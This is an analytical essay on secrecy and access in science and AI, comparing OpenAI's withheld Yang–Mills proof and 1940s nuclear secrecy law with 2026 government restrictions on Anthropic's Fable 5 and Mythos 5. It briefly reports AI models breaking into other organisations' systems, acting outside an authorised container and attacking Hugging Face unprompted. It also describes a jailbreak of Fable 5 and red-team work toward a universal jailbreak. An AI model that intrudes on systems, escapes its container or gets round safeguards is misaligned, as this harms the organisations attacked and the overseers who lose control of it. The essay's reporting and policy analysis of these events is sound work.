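The physics proof ran to 1,147 pages. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before letting anyone else see it. OpenAI gave its reason for the earlier delay in an announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on Columbia mathematician Peter Woit's blog. OpenAI said the model had produced its first Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, and the company had waited for the Lean version, which it finished on 16 October.

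AGMAI pointed to that date in a statement quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), arguing that since the Lean version was complete, there was "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". The group had already advised companies against giving selected people first access. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists its reasons as unequal access, biased selection and the company's use of other people's reputations. The disagreement divided Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, who had written the standard account of the Yang–Mills prize problem together. Jaffe sat on the committee that kept the proof, while Witten belonged to AGMAI.

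The committee had a reasonable concern about computer-checked proofs. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had shown that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match its written one. Hansen thought the Lean code solved the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. Someone therefore had to compare the Lean version of the new proof with what OpenAI claimed. But the computer scientists did their checking while the text was public, and there is no obvious reason the physicists could not have done the same.

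After about a month the committee released everything and acknowledged the controversy. It explained that it had received an important claim it had not asked for, and considered itself responsible for checking the claim before distributing it. Woit, unpersuaded, argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the secrecy prevented experts from challenging OpenAI's publicity. The company had advertised a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles, and Woit found that the proposed theory lacked a Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires. His tone is scathing and he had distrusted the claim from the start, but other physicists could have checked this point on the first day if they had had the text.

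Researchers outside the AI companies were also becoming more secretive. In *Getting Access*, Woit says he heard that some panels at a physics workshop admitted only academics, because participants feared that AI companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models. This is hearsay, but it fits the worry that Buckmaster's case had raised a few weeks earlier.

### Compared with 1940

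The physics proof is the closest recent parallel to the uranium papers, because in both cases only a small group of physicists could read the work. The arrangements differed in most other ways.

| | Uranium papers, 1940 | Yang–Mills proof, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for withholding | Fear of helping Germany build a bomb | Doubt about whether the proof was correct |
| Who decided | Breit's committee and the journal editors | OpenAI, then the committee it had chosen |
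| Who reviewed | Physicists who worked on related problems | Five physicists |
| Who kept credit | The authors, with the original date of submission | OpenAI claimed none; the reviewers get credit for what they write |
| Date of release | None | None, but about a month in practice |
| What the public heard | Nothing | That OpenAI had solved a major problem |

The physicists whose papers Breit held back in 1940 gave up attention to keep a secret, since they could not even mention their discoveries. OpenAI received attention while it kept the proof from its critics. This doesn't prove that it planned the delay for publicity, since handing the decision to distinguished outsiders is an odd way to control a message. But a company that can get attention without publishing has less reason to publish quickly.

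Credit also worked differently. OpenAI has said it will not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries and has asked the groups of experts to make sure the results acknowledge earlier work. People who fear that a model has used their unpublished drafts also need evidence of what went into the model. A recorded date, as in 1940, would help them only if they had submitted their work somewhere before the company announced its result.

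### Proposals for reviewing publication

AI researchers discussed formal review of publications well before these disputes. The most developed proposals came from the Partnership on AI, an organisation whose members include companies, universities and charities. Its white paper makes six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals, most of which ask them to consider harmful consequences earlier and more openly. The organisation's starting point is that researchers should usually publish as openly as possible, and it distinguishes several ways to hold back the exceptions:

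- *Delayed release* waits until protective measures are in place.
- *Staged release* begins with weaker versions, as with GPT-2.
- *Timed release* sets a date in advance.
- *Evented release* waits for something to happen, such as another group coming close to the same result.

Breit's committee and the physicists who held OpenAI's proof both withheld work until some event occurred, and neither had to say when that would be. A fixed release date would have suited the proof better. The physicists could have announced in October that the text would appear in four weeks, whatever they thought of it by then. They would have given up only what they had given up by the end of November anyway, and critics would have known when they could examine the proof.

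The Partnership also suggested a pool of outside experts who would advise on difficult decisions under non-disclosure agreements. It knew how such a system could fail. A company might delay its work for safety while a competitor launched the same thing without precautions. A researcher who kept quiet might lose credit because there was nowhere to register an unpublished finding. And a business might use responsible publication as an excuse to protect its intellectual property.

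In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker before telling the public. The Partnership doubted that AI research could adopt this simpler rule. If researchers discover how to make convincing fake videos, no manufacturer can fix the weakness, because it lies in human eyesight. The researchers could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but they would first have to decide who belongs to that group.

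These proposals would work best with an equivalent of the journal editors who made Breit's system effective. Conferences and journals can refuse a paper whose authors have ignored its dangers, but an AI company can publish on its own website, as OpenAI did with its proofs, or publish nothing. An outside review can persuade a company to wait or to release more, but it cannot force DeepSeek to withhold a method or OpenAI to stop testing its private models on unsolved problems.

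## How governments took control of nuclear knowledge, and whether the law could reach AI research

Breit's committee could keep a paper out of the journals because authors and editors cooperated. It could not choose who worked on uranium or punish a physicist who talked about the work, but by the end of 1946 American officials could do both.

### Contracts and compartments

In June 1940 President Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush. It took over the Briggs committee and paid universities to do uranium research under contract, so physicists who wanted the money had to accept the government's terms on secrecy. Some of the legal basis for secrecy already existed. Wellerstein (2022), in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, traces it to the Espionage Act of 1917, which set punishments for disclosing defence information,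 and to a 1940 executive order that let officials mark military documents "secret", "confidential" or "restricted".

The army took over in 1942, and General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project from that September. Wellerstein lists the project's secrecy methods in his reply to reviewers of his book on nuclear secrecy (in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 15-11*). Officials investigated workers' backgrounds, put laboratories in remote places under code names, censored the staff, spread false information and hid the budget. They also compartmentalised the work, telling each worker only what the assigned task required. Most of the people who ran the uranium plants in Tennessee didn't know they were helping to build a bomb.

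The purpose of the secrecy also changed. Scientists had begun it out of fear of Germany, and Szilard wanted to keep German physicists from thinking about chain reactions. By Wellerstein's account, the project's leaders also wanted to keep Congress from finding out about the work and shutting it down, and later to surprise Japan.

These rules bound people who had joined the project or taken its money, but not physicists who worked something out independently. From 1943 the Office of Censorship also asked newspapers not to mention atomic fission, but *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) notes that compliance was voluntary.

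### What the Smyth Report left out

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a technical history of the atomic bomb project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report was meant to satisfy journalists and physicists, and to show the project's own scientists that they could talk about what it contained but nothing else about the project.

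The report covered the basic physics, much of which had been in print before the war, and the history of how the project was organised. It said very little about the chemistry of plutonium, which had been central to the work. Michael Falcone, one of the roundtable's reviewers, calls the report an astonishingly complete disclosure. That description is fair for the physics and the institutions, but Wellerstein argues in his book that by drawing attention to basic physics and high-level decisions, the report helped protect the technical secrets of the chemists, metallurgists and engineers.

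Officials could therefore use disclosure as a means of control. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) quotes Wellerstein's observation that officials released some information to uphold the importance of withholding the rest. AI companies draw a similar line between test results, which they release, and training methods, which they withhold, though no law sets that line.

### "All data"

Congress spent the year after the war deciding who should control atomic energy. The War Department backed a bill that would have let a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) write its own secrecy rules. Many scientists, including veterans of the Manhattan Project, feared that secrecy would keep expanding and successfully lobbied against the bill.

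Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a bill with almost no secrecy provisions. His first draft treated nuclear weapons like other military technology. The idea of a tank is not classified, but the details of a particular tank may be, and the Espionage Act would protect them. The military doubted that anyone could separate science from its applications so neatly. In early 1946 Groves leaked news of a small Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press, and McMahon's committee replaced the bill's section on the "dissemination" of information with one on "control".

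In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book, Wilson (2021) concludes that the new legal category might never have existed without this leak. That may overstate Groves's role, because the Canadian government already knew about the ring and the news could well have come out before Congress voted. Still, the timing suggests that the broadest secrecy law in American history owed much to a few weeks of alarm.

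The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear work from the army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to Arvin Quist's history *Security Classification of Information*, Congress kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information. The act called the protected information Restricted Data. This covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power (quoted in *About the blog* on Wellerstein's website, Restricted Data). The AEC could remove from this category any data it thought safe to publish.

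Under the 1946 Act, information was secret because of its subject, and the official's job was to recognise it. Normally, an official examines a document and decides whether to classify it. Congress defined secrecy by subject to restrain the AEC, which could narrow the category but never widen it. Congress therefore had to define the category as broadly as it could from the start.

The wording led to the doctrine that nuclear weapons information is "born secret", or classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it. It is uncertain whether the drafters intended this. Wellerstein describes the definition as deliberately broad, but he also finds the Act vague about data from outside the government. Some people read "all data" literally from the start, and officials came to do so over the years. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021), in an interview for the Bulletin of the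 Atomic Scientists, that about three people had probably written and proofread the clause. People who broke the law faced a fine, prison or, until 1969, execution.

### The Philadelphia physicists

Nine physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania were the first to test the government's power over private work. They had spent the war on radar and knew nothing secret about the bomb. In the autumn of 1945, led by William Stephens, they held seminars to work out the bomb's principles from pre-war papers and the Smyth Report. They wanted to show that secrecy was futile, and they compiled their notes into a book.

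The publisher's reviewers warned the authors that the War Department would probably consider parts of the manuscript classified, so the authors sent it to the department and asked for confirmation that it was legal. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, urged the department not to comment, because asking for particular cuts would tell the authors, who had no clearance, which of their guesses were right. Groves disagreed and said a section on bomb design had to be removed.

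The authors gave in on condition that Groves send them a letter saying nobody suspected them of wrongdoing, but he declined to write it. When the AEC took over in January 1947, it worried about the 30 or 40 copies already in circulation, and an FBI agent asked Stephens to list from memory who had them. The book came out in late 1948 without the offending section and attracted almost no notice. By then Robert Vought, who had worked on the book as a graduate student, was having to explain his part in it at his security clearance hearing.

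Nobody in this case used the Act's powers or established that they covered private work. The government got what it wanted because the authors had asked for its opinion. Until the late 1970s, the AEC and the agencies that replaced it mostly followed Bradbury's advice and said nothing about private speculation. This was easier because few people published any.

### Britain shut out

The Act also shut out Britain, a wartime ally. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec in August 1943, and a year later the two leaders agreed to continue the collaboration after the war. Falcone notes that the Americans had needed a surprising degree of British agreement before they could release the Smyth Report. But the Act made no exception for Britain. It banned exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress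 was satisfied that international safeguards existed, and its rules on Restricted Data prevented the sharing of weapons information.

Secrecy was part of the reason, since most members of Congress had never heard of the wartime agreements. McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that he had not seen them either, and that there would have been no such Act if he had.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. A limited exchange of information began in 1948, and Congress allowed somewhat more in 1954. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, when Congress permitted the exchange of design information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain, which had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before, was the only country that qualified.

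### Reopening part of the field

Part of the field reopened in the 1950s. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The following year Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to let private companies build reactors and see the Restricted Data they needed to do so. The new law also let the AEC declassify data that posed no "undue risk", an easier standard to meet than the old one. Congress did not relax the rules on weapons, and it added their "design" to the definition of Restricted Data.

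In August 1955 scientists from more than 70 countries met in Geneva for a UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. American, Soviet, British and French physicists presented reactor research that their governments had kept secret for over a decade, and found that they had often measured the same quantities independently.

Governments can loosen control over one subject while keeping it tight over another. Wilson describes how American officials tried to separate "safe" knowledge of peaceful research and power from "dangerous" knowledge of weapons. But the boundary was unstable, because peaceful technology could serve military purposes. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

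From the 1960s, companies also wanted to work on uranium-enrichment centrifuges and laser fusion, both close to weapons research. For laser fusion, the government asked a committee to decide what should be secret. Its members were physicists from universities and physicists from the national laboratories who knew about the weapons. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that they tried to let the science develop openly while keeping certain military implications secret. They had to revise their decisions as the subject changed. In the 1990s Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, declassified most of the laser fusion work that was still secret.

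### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland was an anti-nuclear activist with little training in physics and no security clearance. He believed he had worked out the general principle of the hydrogen bomb by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles, including one by the physicist Edward Teller. He wanted to show that secrecy kept the public from debating nuclear weapons.

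The Department of Energy, the AEC's successor, declared the article Restricted Data, and President Carter approved a request for a court order to stop its publication. American courts almost never allow prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In that case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

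Judge Robert Warren thought the hydrogen bomb was different. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights to protect. In March 1979 he granted an injunction and rejected the magazine's claim that the Act was too vague to apply to it.

Wellerstein describes how the government's case weakened on appeal. Morland's lawyers showed that he had pieced the article together from unclassified sources, and the government accidentally released classified information during the proceedings. It also had trouble connecting general drawings of a weapon to any particular harm. A state that read the article would still have needed the materials, the engineers and years of work.

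In September, before the appeal judges had ruled, the newspaper *Madison Press Connection* printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government declared the case moot and dropped it, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. Wellerstein calls the mootness an excuse, because the judges had seemed inclined to doubt that the "born secret" provision was constitutional. The letter did make the injunction pointless, but dropping the case also let the government avoid a probable defeat.

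As a result, no higher court has decided whether Congress can classify what a private person works out from public sources. Warren's order does not bind other courts, and the provision remains law. Secrecy News reports that the government last used its power to classify privately produced nuclear information in 2001. The government has usually relied on the Espionage Act against spies and leakers, and "born secret" has served mainly to encourage journalists and scientists to cooperate. Morland's drawings became the standard public picture of the hydrogen bomb largely because the government had tried to suppress them.

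### Whether Congress could classify AI research

A nuclear weapon is the easiest case for a law against publishing, and the government nearly lost it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, considered whether a similar law could cover AI. Both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they call classifying research a sound policy, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal difficulties. Their argument has six steps:

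1. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, covers academic research. It probably covers commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.
2. Training algorithms probably count as speech, but model weights probably do not.
3. If the government classifies research and stops someone from publishing it, that is a prior restraint.
4. Courts allow a prior restraint only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable damage.
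5. There is not yet hard evidence that AI research would cause such damage.
6. No federal agency has the power to classify private AI research, so Congress would have to grant it.

The claim about algorithms relies heavily on *Bernstein v. United States*. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and required a licence to publish it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish and teach it. A district court agreed in 1996 that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech. An appeals panel upheld the result in 1999, but its ruling did not cover object code, the version that a machine runs.

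Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code. Engineers discuss training algorithms and students learn them in courses, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. The comparison seems right for most purposes, though researchers publish weights so that others can study a model or check a result, and a court might see that as scientific communication.

*Bernstein* is also weaker support than their account suggests. They describe Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws, which it wasn't, and say the government withdrew the case before it could reach the Supreme Court. In fact the appeal court withdrew the 1999 opinion so that more of its judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed the export rules before they did. *Junger v. Daley*, decided by another appeal court in 2000, is a better precedent. It also held that source code is protected, and added that judges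 should consider what the code does when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. Since then courts have upheld restrictions on software that defeats copy protection and on computer files for making guns.

A "secret" label did not stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, and the government had to go to court. But the argument about prior restraint applies less to people who work for the government, because they can agree in advance to keep its secrets. The current executive order on classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, which can include research that a company does under contract. An AI company that accepted such a contract could have its results classified without any new law. Bush's committee gained control of uranium research this way in 1940, but frontier laboratories need the money less than the physicists did.

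If a company refused to comply, the government would find it hard to prove that publication would cause damage. When Mark and Scher wrote, they could say that AI had not demonstrated any destructive power. The attack on Hugging Face makes this less convincing, because nobody had told OpenAI's models to carry it out. But it didn't show that publishing a particular training method would cause the next attack. In the *Progressive* case, the government struggled to connect a magazine article to the use of a weapon, even though the weapon's power was known. It would have a better chance against a paper that explained how to remove the safeguards from a model known to help with biological weapons. A judge who reasoned as Warren did might also accept weaker evidence because the possible harm was so great, though the appeal judges in 1979 seem to have found that argument less persuasive.

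Mark and Scher's argument about authority is stronger. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. In 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. President Biden based his 2023 order on AI, since revoked, partly on the Defense Production Act, but that law exists to secure supplies for national defence and would be an odd basis for telling researchers what they may publish.

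Even with a new statute, the agency could take between seven months and a year to issue a significant rule, not counting the time needed to write it. The White House budget office can review a proposed rule for 90 days, public comment can last between 30 and 180 days, and a final review can take another 90 days. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend, but that would give officials the freedom to expand secrecy that Congress was careful to deny the AEC in 1946.

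### Licensing models instead of papers

Mark and Scher think the government would find it easier to require approval before a company releases a model, whether through open weights or a paid service. The First Amendment might hardly apply if courts treated weights as a product. Even if courts treated weights as speech, a licensing system could still survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to a court, and if the government had to justify each refusal.

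For the most difficult cases, they rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to groups listed as terrorist organisations, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the case concerned help given directly to a listed group, and the Court stressed that the charity could still say whatever it liked independently. A developer who puts weights on a public website isn't working with anyone in particular.

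The difference between papers and models still matters. Governments would most want to keep model weights from spreading, because leaking them would do the most harm. Weights are like computer viruses, which Wellerstein gave D'Agostino as an example of written code that is itself the finished technology. Courts are therefore least likely to treat weights as speech, while algorithmic insight has stronger legal protection.

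### Defining the subject

A law against publishing AI research would also have to define which research it covers. After the *Progressive* case, the House of Representatives report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined three areas in which officials claimed power over work done outside the government: inventions submitted for patents, cryptography, and Restricted Data. A patent examiner examines a particular invention, and cryptography is a fairly narrow discipline. Restricted Data is defined much more broadly, but all of it concerns either a weapon or the scarce material that goes into one. A physicist could usually tell whether work involved uranium enrichment.

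Mark and Scher say little about how Congress would define dangerous AI research. They compare computer chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science, but chips and algorithms have many harmless uses. Congress could write the definition in at least three ways, each with serious problems.

| Restricted subject | What it would cover unnecessarily | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for training models above a set amount of compute | Techniques found in every textbook | A method that achieves the same result with less compute |
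| Methods that make models better at a dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen | Almost any general improvement, since a better model is better at most tasks | Methods whose effects nobody has tested |
| A list of named methods | Fairly little | Anything invented since the last revision |

A definition as broad as "all data" would be even worse in AI, because millions of people work with the technology. A student who found a more efficient way to train a small model might create a state secret without knowing it, since nobody could tell how well the method worked at a larger scale until someone with more compute tried it. American courts also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to know what is forbidden. Judge Warren rejected that objection to the definition of Restricted Data, but an AI version would face it every time someone published a new method.

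A list of forbidden methods would be clearer, but Bradbury noticed the problem with one in 1946. If the list were public, foreign laboratories would learn which methods were worth trying, and if it were secret, researchers would have to guess what was forbidden. The AEC had the same problem in 1947, when it issued a statement that began "The areas in which we can make no comment are as follows".

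Congress could avoid some of this by restricting information about particular weapons instead of AI methods. For example, it could restrict test results that show how to get useful instructions for a particular pathogen out of a model, but leave research on how models learn unrestricted. Congress may already have done this for nuclear weapons. If "all data" means what officials have long said it means, a bomb design produced by a chatbot would be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared, no matter who typed the question, though no court has considered such a case.

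None of these definitions would bind researchers abroad. In 1946 Congress could assume that Americans held most of the secrets it wanted to protect, and it kept them even from Britain. Chinese companies now publish many of their training methods, so a law that stopped American laboratories from publishing would cut off a large source of algorithmic insight but not the Chinese one.

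## Who is allowed to use and test the strongest AI models

Congress would have to pass a new law to classify AI research, but American officials have already restricted finished models without one. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, three days after the company put one of them on general sale. AI companies also set their own restrictions, usually without government involvement.

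### Four kinds of access

A company can sell a model worldwide without showing anyone outside how it trained the model. "Access" can mean any of four things.

| Kind of access | Who has it in late 2026 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Using a released model | Paying customers in many countries, for versions with strong safeguards; selected organisations, for versions with fewer | The company, sometimes after a request or order from the US government |
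| Testing a model before release | US government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute for some models, and private testers | The company, with growing influence from the White House |
| Holding the weights | The developer alone, for the strongest American models; anyone, for open-weight models | The developer |
| Seeing how a company trains a model and uses it internally | Staff, and a few outside evaluators under contract | The company, though European regulators can demand some of this |

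A user sends requests and reads the answers, but may not see everything the model writes. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic never gives customers of its newest models the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Testers also work mainly by sending requests, but they get the model earlier than users do, and sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw their access.

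Researchers can't tell from a model's weights what data went into it or what its maker does with it. A copy of the weights would hardly have helped Tristan Buckmaster find out whether OpenAI had trained a model on his drafts, since he needed someone who could look at the company's records.

### What the companies hold back

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the main difference to classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers. If a classifier detects a possible cyberattack, it blocks the request, and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

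Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. At launch it expected them to act in less than 5% of sessions, according to Verdict, but customers still complained. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with the next version, in September, the company promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users.

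Mythos 5's customers came from Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models for defensive cybersecurity. In early June it had about 200 members in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The US government was a member.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to TechSpot, it was reserved for approved organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) adds that only certain US organisations could have it at first. This excluded Glasswing's foreign members, although Anthropic had trusted them with an earlier Mythos model a few months before and their work had not changed. They could still buy Fable 5.1. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and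 international partners, which suggests that the company no longer decided alone who could use the model.

OpenAI sells its model under one name but restricts some of its functions. It classified GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Security specialists outside that group can pay for Astra but can't use the functions most relevant to their work. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

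Neither arrangement limits what the companies do with their own models. OpenAI ran its mathematics model on thousands of problems while no outsider could use it. Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5 before the company offered it to anyone else for biology, and Anthropic says they sped up parts of drug design about tenfold.

Outsiders have trouble finding out about internal use even when they ask. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, though a letter from one congressman does not oblige a company to answer. His published reply called the company's answer insufficient (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Anthropic had not released the logs he wanted or addressed how often an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container in the past year.

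### The order of 12 June

A White House executive order of 2 June had already set up what RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes as a "voluntary" preview, in which the US government examines certain models before any other partner does. The threshold for including a model is classified, so the public cannot tell which models qualify.

The events that followed took less than a month.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
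|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both; Anthropic suspends them for everybody |
| 23 June | Legion, a legal software company, sues the government |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

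The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign employees, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and users regained access the following day.

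In September, Business Standard and other outlets wrote that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. They were referring to this order, which was no longer in force by then. "Releasing" is imprecise, since Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days when the order came.

The dispute began when a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, reached the government. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model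 to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result, but anyone could buy access to most of the models it named, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. If the claim is true, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could already do with other models.

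Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily someone else could find the technique

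If Anthropic's evidence is accurate, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. That result serves Anthropic's interests, but a government that wanted to justify such an order would have to answer the same question about existing tools.

Some people suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But the White House also put pressure on OpenAI, although only Anthropic received an order. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners.

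Anthropic got the order lifted partly by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for official testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic presents these commitments as collaboration, and some extended work it was already doing, but it couldn't refuse much while its best product was off the market.

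SC Media UK also says that Fable 5 came back after Anthropic introduced nationality checks. Anthropic doesn't mention any in its account, and it restored the model to users worldwide, so it would have had little reason to check nationality.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent procedure. Amodei had called for that power in an essay shortly before the order arrived.

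### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a way to notify a single company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the Anthropic case the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

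Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the department cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to all foreign nationals who were not lawful US residents, such as a Canadian programmer in Toronto. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits an AI model better, but it doesn't establish that using one is an export.

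Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might control, and its legal case gets weaker from the first to the last:

- *The weights* are plainly technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a rule about them would affect only the company's foreign staff, possibly including people it needed to repair the safeguards.
- *Dangerous answers* might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop tools that export law already controls, such as software for cyberattacks.
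- *Any use of the model* is the broadest category and the one the order seems to have covered.

For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the idea of a deemed export, under which the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as sending it to that person's home country. But a customer who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not the weights or the source code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

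The government's best reply is that models can be distilled, meaning that someone can put a huge number of questions to a model and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this with its models. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which engineers can sometimes do with ordinary software, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a court might think distillation the more serious leak if it can reproduce much of what made the model valuable.

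Congress also seems to have doubted that the law covered remote use. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to remote use. The House may only have been acting out of caution, but the bill doesn't help the government's case.

Legion sued because its programmers in Canada had lost access. It argued, among other things, that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which a different law protects from some economic sanctions. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never have to rule on it, much as the appeal judges never ruled on the *Progressive* article. Mark and Scher expected a new agency rule on AI research to take most of a year, but the Commerce Department made a model unavailable worldwide within hours by using an old power in a new way. It is still unclear whether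 the department was entitled to do so.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Foreign testers depend on the same companies and officials. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. It also helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model. According to InfoQ, outside hackers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, but the Institute had made progress towards one in early testing. This gave Anthropic a practical reason to keep inviting the Institute.

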